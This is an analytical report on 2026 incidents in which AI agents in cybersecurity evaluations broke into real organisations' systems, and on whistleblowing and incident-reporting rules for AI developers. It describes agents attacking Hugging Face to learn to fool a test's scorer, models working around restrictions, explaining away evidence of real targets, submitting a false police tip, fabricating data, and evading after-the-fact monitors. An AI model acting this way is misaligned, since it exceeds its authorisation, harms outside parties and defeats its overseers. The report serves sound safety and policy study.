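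The agents' heavy use took the server down late on 4 July. The next day responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They closed the route the agents had used, and on 6 July OpenAI told the server software's maker about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board, or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

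Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to the test, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did | Where the chain from event to lesson broke |
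|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response | Reporting or escalation |
| 27 June | A hacking test was behind the scanning of the internal network | Investigated, and let the test run | Analysis |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a server | Shut it down and closed the known route | Escalation |
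| 7 July | The known route was closed | Resumed testing | Removing the cause |
| 19 July | Something was misusing the rebuilt server | Began stopping the test within six hours | Noticing, eight days after the first break-in |

OpenAI's staff were the first to see the models misbehave in May and June, but Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

### Recognition, escalation and the authority to stop

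The advice of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but it is the easiest failure to understand. ExploitGym is designed to make models attack computers, so signs of an attack were roughly what a responder would expect. Under a fair substitution test, many other responders would probably have let the evaluation run too. The message board should have been harder to dismiss, because the evaluation did not call for agents to talk to each other. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist.

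By 27 June two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board, but a week later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it. This was a failure to escalate, that is, to pass a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. Nobody put together the warnings before the crash of flight 514 either, but those came from separate organisations rather than from within one company.

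The repair of 5 and 6 July fixed the server but did not address the underlying cause. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The test also gave agents a reason to look for workarounds, because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and its creators had suggested that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When testing resumed, agents with the same habits faced the same tasks and found another flaw in about a day.

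It is unclear who could have ordered a halt on 27 June. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who makes such decisions, which suggests that its staff did not know either. An on-call responder faces a different choice from the pilot in the decision model. Suppose the responder would lose 1 unit of goodwill by halting a test needlessly and 9 by letting a serious attack continue. A self-interested responder would halt the test only if the chance of a serious attack were above 10 per cent. If an attack would harm the company 999 times as much as a needless halt, the company should want a halt at anything above 0.1 per cent. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that its responders were thinking about their own standing. But a company that leaves the decision to individuals, and is in a hurry to release a model, should expect them to set the threshold too high.

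Most of this account comes from OpenAI itself. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore covers none of the three earlier warnings, but it does show why outside investigators are useful. OpenAI emphasised in its own report that agents looked for the test's solutions online. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer into accepting them. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable study of how its staff handled the warnings, although the company says it is still reviewing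 its processes.

### Whether fear kept people quiet

There is no direct evidence that fear of punishment kept anyone at OpenAI from reporting the agents' behaviour before the break-in. OpenAI's report describes people who failed to recognise a danger or pass it on, but does not explain their motives.

There is better evidence of pressure to release models on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees alerted top executives months before the break-in. The article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, describes emails in which they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on schedule. The employees said no extra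 security measures followed.

These two employees warned the right people, so a promise not to punish them would have changed nothing. Their position was closer to that of the Washington controllers who asked for the helicopter route to be moved. Their warning was general, and the emails described in the article do not mention the agents' message board. However, OpenAI's own analysis largely supports their warning. The company estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

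OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to a Chinese summary of the article (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). Such channels do not help much if executives have already decided that the schedule comes first, and staff who expect to be overruled for that reason may stop using them.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model releases, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company rushed from one launch to the next with less caution than he thought necessary. He wants AI developers to copy the layered protections of aviation and nuclear power, according to a Xinhua story in 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). In November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting competition ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's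 *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

On 1 October, after the incident, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. In an open letter a week later, the three said that the company's communications about the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak" up (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

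The two sides disagree about why the three were dismissed. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once needed for work and had asked the IT department to remove. OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

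Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the three did. But even if OpenAI is right about the misconduct, just culture requires that people know in advance which conduct will be punished. An employee who works with METR and has heard only that three colleagues mishandled information cannot tell which conversations are safe. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, but it could still explain the decision in writing to the dismissed person and tell everyone else which kinds of contact with outside investigators it allows.

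The claim of a chilling effect comes from people with a grievance and, unlike the evidence from Schiphol, is not supported by counts. OpenAI could test it by comparing how many concerns staff raised before and after 1 October, using the alerts from its automatic monitors as a separate count of misbehaviour. The dismissals came more than two months after the break-in, so they cannot have caused the earlier warnings to fail.

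### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

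Claude was told in its instructions for these tests that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. Neither company had noticed, and neither had the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published.

Anthropic's failure came at the first step, detection. The evidence had been in its transcripts for up to three months, but nobody had searched for it, so there was no warning to escalate and no reporter to protect. When Anthropic did search, it took two days to reach the main findings. The outcome was more encouraging than that of United's notice, because another developer's public account of its failure led Anthropic to find its own. In the following weeks, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks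 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that might involve the internet, and found nothing else as serious.

### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and because the instructions supported this, the company took it as Claude's honest belief. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. It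 also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

A hospital manager has the same difficulty with a nurse who says that a shortcut seemed harmless. Anthropic, however, could run the substitution test almost literally, by restarting a model at a chosen point in the transcript and changing the evidence in front of it. The results differed between models:

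- **Claude Mythos 5** had published malicious software that 15 outside systems went on to run. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** had attacked a company that it recognised as real, on the assumption that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
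- **An internal research model** had stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. In July Anthropic had found this encouraging. On most of the reruns, the model kept attacking.

The third result shows how a near miss can reassure people. The model had stopped once, and Anthropic had no way to know that this was probably luck until it reran the episode.

The revision matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. Disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have removed the cause if the models had been misled, but it removes only one opportunity for harm if they tend to explain away evidence that they are causing it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because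 the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic published its third disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. It described unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

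In one case in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The complaint is fair, because a homicide detective might have followed up a more convincing tip long before Anthropic mentioned it. It also covers two separate delays. If Anthropic took most of the two months to notice the tip, it needs better monitoring. If it noticed quickly and then took weeks to tell the police, it needs a rule about when to inform the people affected. In July, within four days of starting its search, Anthropic had told the victims it could reach, so it can do this quickly when it treats an incident as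 serious.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's plan addresses most of the points at which its own warnings failed. In August it was developing a severity scale for signs of misbehaviour, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. Each level will trigger a set response. A new protocol will set out how warnings from monitors or employees reach the right people and which teams must take part. The company also promised to decide who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart, the kind of decision made on 7 July.

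OpenAI has also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had taken control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account, and a halt after one hour would have come before either action.

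This reverses the situation on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. It should also spare the responder in the example most of the personal consequences of a needless halt, because anyone who pauses a test is only following the rule. But frequent false alarms could teach responders to clear alerts quickly, just as controllers got used to collision warnings. OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's notice is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the alert of 27 June gave staff two weeks' notice.

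OpenAI has meanwhile split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved some of its work into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument for this change, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. That worry is reasonable, but in June nobody could see several teams' warnings at once, and the new protocol will have to give someone that role.

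Anthropic's measures mostly aim to detect misbehaviour. It has hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside firms that run hacking tests and added tests for the behaviours it found. Its new live monitors reliably caught these behaviours in trials. Separate monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Automatic monitoring therefore does not yet provide an independent count of misbehaviour like the one radar provides for aircraft, and developers still need people to report what they notice.

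### Protection for the person who raises the alarm

OpenAI's incident response plan specifies how warnings should be handled but makes no promise about how the employees who give them will be treated. It does not offer confidentiality, prohibit using a report against its author, or provide for a third party to receive reports. The research leader's statement that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns is a general assurance, made during a dispute about whether it had just done so. The rule on pausing tests gives responders some protection, but it does not protect employees outside the response team who notice something odd.

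Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching its fixes as if the responsibility were its own, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". It was explaining why it would not blame its testing partner. In software companies, a blameless postmortem looks for the causes of a failure without singling out individuals. The phrase is not a commitment about discipline, though it could give some comfort to an employee who had misconfigured a test.

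Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to a protection, because it lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. If OpenAI had given Korbak similar written permission, it would at least have been clearer which of his conversations with METR were allowed. But Anthropic's agreement initially runs for eight weeks and concerns incidents that the company already knows about. An employee who discovers a new incident after METR has left would need some other assurance.

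## Reporting channels and protections at AI developers

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer sets up a hacking test for a model and forgets to disconnect one machine from the internet. The model breaks into another company's system. The engineer can report this to a manager, the developer can report it to a regulator, and the developer can ask the model to describe what it did. Reporting could get the engineer dismissed and expose the developer to lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The model's training may have rewarded it for covering up failures.

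The evidence about pilots and nurses applies mainly to individual engineers, and it does not show that an authority should also spare the company that employs them from punishment. A company decides how much to spend on precautions, and it profits from releasing an AI model sooner, so it resembles the calculating offender in the economists' models much more than a tired nurse does.

### OpenAI's exit terms and its later policy

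In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks that worried the signatories were still legal.

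That October, OpenAI became the first developer of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version on 12 January. Staff can report concerns to a manager, to the personnel, compliance or legal departments, or through a 24-hour line that accepts anonymous reports. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report concerns to government agencies.

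The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version of its Raising Concerns Policy. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the revision at least partly addresses eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. The policy grew from 3 pages to 13 and now treats AI safety as a separate category with its own reviewers. OpenAI commits to acknowledging a report within two business days and giving an update within 30 days. In cases about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it also checks on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

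AIWI still found no way to appeal the outcome and no published measure of how well the system works. It was also unclear how independent the compliance team is of the company's lawyers and executives, or whether an employee could enforce the ban on retaliation in court beyond what the law already requires.

AIWI nevertheless called this the most comprehensive policy any frontier developer had published, though there were few to compare it with. As of January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety rules, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing. AIWI thinks the unpublished policies are unlikely to be stronger. That is plausible, but a company can treat people well without publishing its rules, and employees may be able to read them even if the public can't.

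Some of AIWI's advice to employees is more alarming than its evidence justifies. AIWI warns that raising a concern internally may increase the danger, and cites research in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people probably tell their employer first. If 95 per cent of whistleblowers do so, they would make up about 95 per cent of the cases even if both routes were equally risky. AIWI has a better argument in *Digital Realty*, where the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation protections of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, do not cover people who report only internally.

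OpenAI also distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, which it forbids except when the law protects the disclosure. The distinction is reasonable, but employees have to be able to apply it. In the dispute over the three safety staff it dismissed in the autumn, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them said talking to outside investigators had been his job.

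### A channel for reporting model misbehaviour

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a separate process for model misbehaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they need no investigation, and within 12 if they need a minor one. Complex cases, generally those involving other companies, will take longer. Security and legal obligations can also delay the release of details.

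Under this process, the team that noticed agents leaving each other messages in May would have had an obvious place to report it. OpenAI published six cases along with the process. In one, models similarly used an internal software repository to exchange answers across separate training runs. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then fabricated earnings data when it couldn't retrieve the real figures. The oldest case dates from October 2025, so the public learned of it about eleven months later.

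Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree. This gives these cases the appeal process that AIWI had found missing. However, two employees say top executives had already put the release schedule ahead of the employees' warning about weak monitoring. An appeal to someone outside management would be a stronger safeguard.

### What whistleblower law covers

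California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its threshold. An employee who warns of a danger has protection only if the danger is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. (The law also protects reports that the developer has broken the act itself.)

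The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A safety tester would qualify, while a product engineer who saw the same thing might not. OpenAI's anonymous line is open to everyone, from which AIWI infers that the company counts all its staff as covered. AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy omits several commitments that the California law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors.

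New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, mainly sets duties for developers. Employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which Sayidali and colleagues single out as an exception because its protection extends beyond reports of lawbreaking.

No federal whistleblower law was written specifically for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August. The bill would protect employees who report, inside the company or to the government, what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also stop employers from forcing disputes into private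 arbitration. The amendment would also cover contractors.

Either would be a great improvement for someone who believes a model is about to do serious harm, but would be of little use for reporting near misses. It would have been hard to argue in May that the agents' message board at OpenAI was a substantial and specific danger to the public. An employee who waits until an observation meets that standard may not report it until after the break-in.

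A ban on retaliation is also hard to enforce because employers can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and not for her objections. She denies the accusation. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may decide not to raise their own objections.

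### Accusing others and admitting one's own mistake

Legislators designed whistleblower protection for people who accuse someone else, usually their employer. It forbids the employer to punish them for speaking, but not for actions of their own that they disclose.

In the decision model, retaliation is added to the ordinary penalty for the mistake. Suppose the engineer who left the machine online would lose the equivalent of $10,000 if the company found out, and the company has a 2 per cent chance of finding out if the engineer stays silent. An engineer who stays silent then loses $200 on average. One who confesses loses $10,000 even if a ban on retaliation is perfectly enforced, because the ban doesn't remove the ordinary penalty.

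| Who reports the machine left online | What a ban on retaliation does | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who noticed it | Forbids the company to punish the report | A way to report without getting the engineer dismissed |
| The engineer, who forgot to disconnect it | Forbids only extra punishment for having spoken | A promise not to punish an honest mistake |
| The engineer, who left it online on purpose to save time | The same | Probably nothing, since just culture would allow discipline |

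Software companies already have a practice that comes closer to meeting the engineer's need. In a blameless review, or postmortem, the people involved in a failure write down what happened, what they knew at each point, what caused the failure and what the company will change. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) tells reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. It describes an engineer whose update took down an important service for four minutes. The engineer reversed it at once and later described the episode at a company meeting, and colleagues responded with applause and bonuses. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, drew on Dekker's work when he promoted the practice in 2012.

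Blameless reviews are a reasonable basis for reporting at an AI developer, but they were designed for different failures. They typically follow data loss or an outage that users can see. Everyone already knows that something went wrong, so the review serves to explain why. A machine left online overnight with no visible result would not trigger a review. Developers would need to add triggers such as an agent crossing a boundary, even if it did no harm.

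The review is also only a custom. American technology companies can usually dismiss staff at any time, and a manager who has read an employee's frank account of a mistake can hold it against them in the next round of layoffs. A lawyer suing the company may be able to demand the document. The presumption of good intentions also leaves unclear what happens when someone acted in bad faith. Developers could fix part of this by promising in writing not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report and by defining the exceptions in advance, much as airlines do in their agreements with pilots. However, pilots have unions to negotiate and enforce those agreements, and AI staff almost never do.

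### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face break-in

Separately, laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and all three define the term identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply this definition to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

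Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the catastrophic threshold in California's whistleblower rule. Nobody was hurt, so only the last category could apply. It requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that this happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

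Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had merely used every means available to solve their tasks. The case for deception grew stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, so it was probably not "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company. The last condition is still the hardest to meet, because the attack's effects were limited and fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

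Even a company that wanted to comply would struggle to know whether it had to report an incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that the facts needed to decide are often those an investigation is meant to uncover. They propose requiring developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or that expose a failure of safety measures, even when nobody has been harmed.

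The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which OpenAI has signed, adds more detailed rules, including a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description much better than it fits the American one. But the act applies to models on the European market, and one of the two models involved was still unreleased.

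| Rule | What a company must report | First deadline | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Physical or catastrophic harm, or deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days | Arguably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | Arguably not, and the act was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for such a breach | Arguably, at least for the released model |
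| SAFE (a proposal) | An AI system's unauthorised access to somebody else's system | 4 business days | Yes |

OpenAI announced the break-in the day after it compared evidence with Hugging Face, sooner than any of these deadlines required. It had earlier warnings of network scanning on 27 June and a compromised server on 5 July, but probably none of the laws in the table would have required it to report either, because the agents had not yet broken into another company. Other developers could have learned from these near misses in time.

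Companies that would rather not report can also take advantage of vague thresholds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research on American laws that require companies to notify people when hackers steal their data. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not notify people even when the hackers had also taken the encryption key. After states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Car makers used similar tactics when the road safety regulator did not make clear which defect documents they had to hand over. One denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled its cars for it.

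The American rules may change. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

### SAFE and the comparison with NASA

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed voluntary scheme whose members would report incidents confidentially. The exchange would look for recurring failures and recommend remedies. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others drafted the proposal through the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced it on 4 August, and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists it as a request for comments.

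Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposed exchange for incident reports. Members would have to report an AI system that enters another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts and records of the agent's actions. Members would send the exchange a first report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish the basic facts within 30 days and explain within 90 days what they had fixed.

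The draft also does not make reporting depend on intent. A company could not withhold a report on the grounds that its model had believed the target was simulated, which was Anthropic's first explanation for its own models' break-ins in July. The rule is sensible because Anthropic took about two months to revise that explanation.

The Linux Foundation and Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, both cite NASA's reporting system as a model, but neither describes it accurately. The foundation writes that the system was designed to analyse and respond to accidents, but NASA's protections don't cover accidents. Boitano compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. The comparison suits accident investigation, but NASA's analysts rely on voluntary reports.

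The more important difference is that SAFE's members are organisations. A pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline, whereas an engineer's near miss would reach SAFE only if the engineer told the company and the company chose to pass it on. SAFE therefore depends on each member's internal reporting, but does nothing to protect the employees who report. According to Axios, it also offers no legal protection to a company that reports something damaging. The alliance relies on security companies' existing habit of sharing information about threats.

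Those companies do routinely share information, but mostly about attackers. A developer that reports its own model's break-in at another firm is closer to admitting wrongdoing. Cybersecurity Dive also notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance, so the exchange would begin without the two developers whose incidents prompted it.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE lacks a trusted public body. Governments could take part only as observers. He wants reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default, and he would not let the company involved make the final decision on whether publication is safe.

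Publishing the lessons would help developers outside the alliance, much as United's notice about the Dulles approach could have helped TWA's pilots. It could also weaken one reason to join, because companies could read everyone else's lessons without contributing their own. They would then need some other incentive to report.

### FLARE-AI and flaws that several companies share

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI on 1 July. Anyone can use FLARE-AI to report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. It is designed to send each report to everyone who needs to see it, so that warnings don't reach only one company. A person who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of four companies' models would fill in one form instead of four. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive the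 reports.

Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) runs CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Its researchers plan to connect FLARE-AI to that process so the centre can give a flaw a standard identification number and notify every affected supplier.

Such routing matters because people tend to complain to whoever they dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. The US Coast Guard already runs a single contact point that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and other events, and forwards them to the right agency.

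FLARE-AI suits outside researchers and users, who can report what they observe in a released model but could not have seen the notes that agents left on OpenAI's internal server.

### Who could receive the reports

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and health care. They found that regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which hold companies to account, while bodies without enforcement powers tend to run the systems designed for learning. Few systems try to do both, because a company will not volunteer its failures to an agency that may fine it for them.

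They also argue that regulators may prefer not to hear about incidents that make them look bad. The FAA's incomplete counts of near collisions after the controllers' strike may be an example.

Several existing bodies could receive reports about AI as a third party. Members of Congress have proposed voluntary reporting to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. CERT/CC already handles confidential reports of software flaws. A research organisation such as METR has the expertise, but it depends on developers for access to their models. SAFE would have its members' cooperation, but an employee with a complaint about a member would be less likely to trust a body run by the industry.

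A neutral body to receive reports may be easier to find than an incentive for it to offer. NASA can promise pilots secrecy, but many report because of a waiver from the FAA, which would otherwise penalise them. An AI engineer's employer imposes the penalty, so only the employer or a new law can waive it. A federal waiver for AI companies would also do little while no federal agency can penalise them for near misses like the one OpenAI had in June.

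The receiver would also struggle to hide who had reported. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing names because there are dozens of airlines and many thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and perhaps ten people know the details of a particular test, so a report specific enough to be useful could identify its author to any manager who read it. The engineer might also break a confidentiality agreement by sending it, but developers could prevent this by giving written permission, as Anthropic did when it let its staff share confidential information with METR.

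Wei and Heim doubt that the voluntary aviation programmes are a good model for AI, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models, AI harms cross many industries, and a close partnership with the regulator could lead the regulator to serve the companies. They add that NASA's model has not succeeded elsewhere, citing the railways, where only 23 of some 800 companies took part. That claim is too sweeping, given Britain's CHIRP and the fall in derailments at some of the railway sites. But the railways' experience does suggest that large companies will stay out of a voluntary scheme if they think their internal channels are good enough, as AI developers may well think.

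A government could make reporting compulsory without having every report lead to prosecution. Denmark's 2001 aviation law did so by combining a duty to report with protection from punishment. The people who read reports to learn from them need to be kept separate from those who decide on penalties. The simplest way is to put them in different organisations, but a strict rule about who may use a report can achieve much of the same effect.

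This suggests that AI developers should have to tell a regulator when a model has harmed or broken into somebody else's system, and that there should be a protected channel for reporting events with no victim. OpenAI would then have had to report the July break-in, and its staff could have sent the June observations to a body with no power over them or the company.

### Whether leniency would shield the companies

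A reader of Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores, objected that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, particularly after a summer of break-ins. Flores also pointed out that radar shows controllers what an aircraft is doing even if the pilot says nothing. Outsiders have no comparable view of what happens inside an AI developer. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion into its systems, but it needed OpenAI to establish whose agents were responsible.

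The objection is sound for penalties for harming others. If a waiver covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would gain by reporting while Hugging Face bore the damage. A company could also spend less on isolating its tests, knowing that a prompt report would limit the consequences. Wei and Heim cite evidence that accountability can improve behaviour. When states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful.

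A developer could also misuse secrecy by putting its agents' logs into a confidential submission to keep them out of court, much as Graff Zivin and Pfaff feared hospitals would do with evidence of errors. American patient safety law suggests a remedy, since it leaves the patient's medical record open to the courts. An AI law could likewise protect an engineer's account of why the machine was online, while keeping the logs open to the courts and the company's liability unchanged.

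A company would then still have reason to fear that its report might lead somebody to the logs. Arnold and Llerena notice a related unfairness in voluntary disclosure, where companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They suggest that laws could let companies report in anonymous or combined form and keep trade secrets confidential. They also warn against tying the duty to report to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, because a company could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

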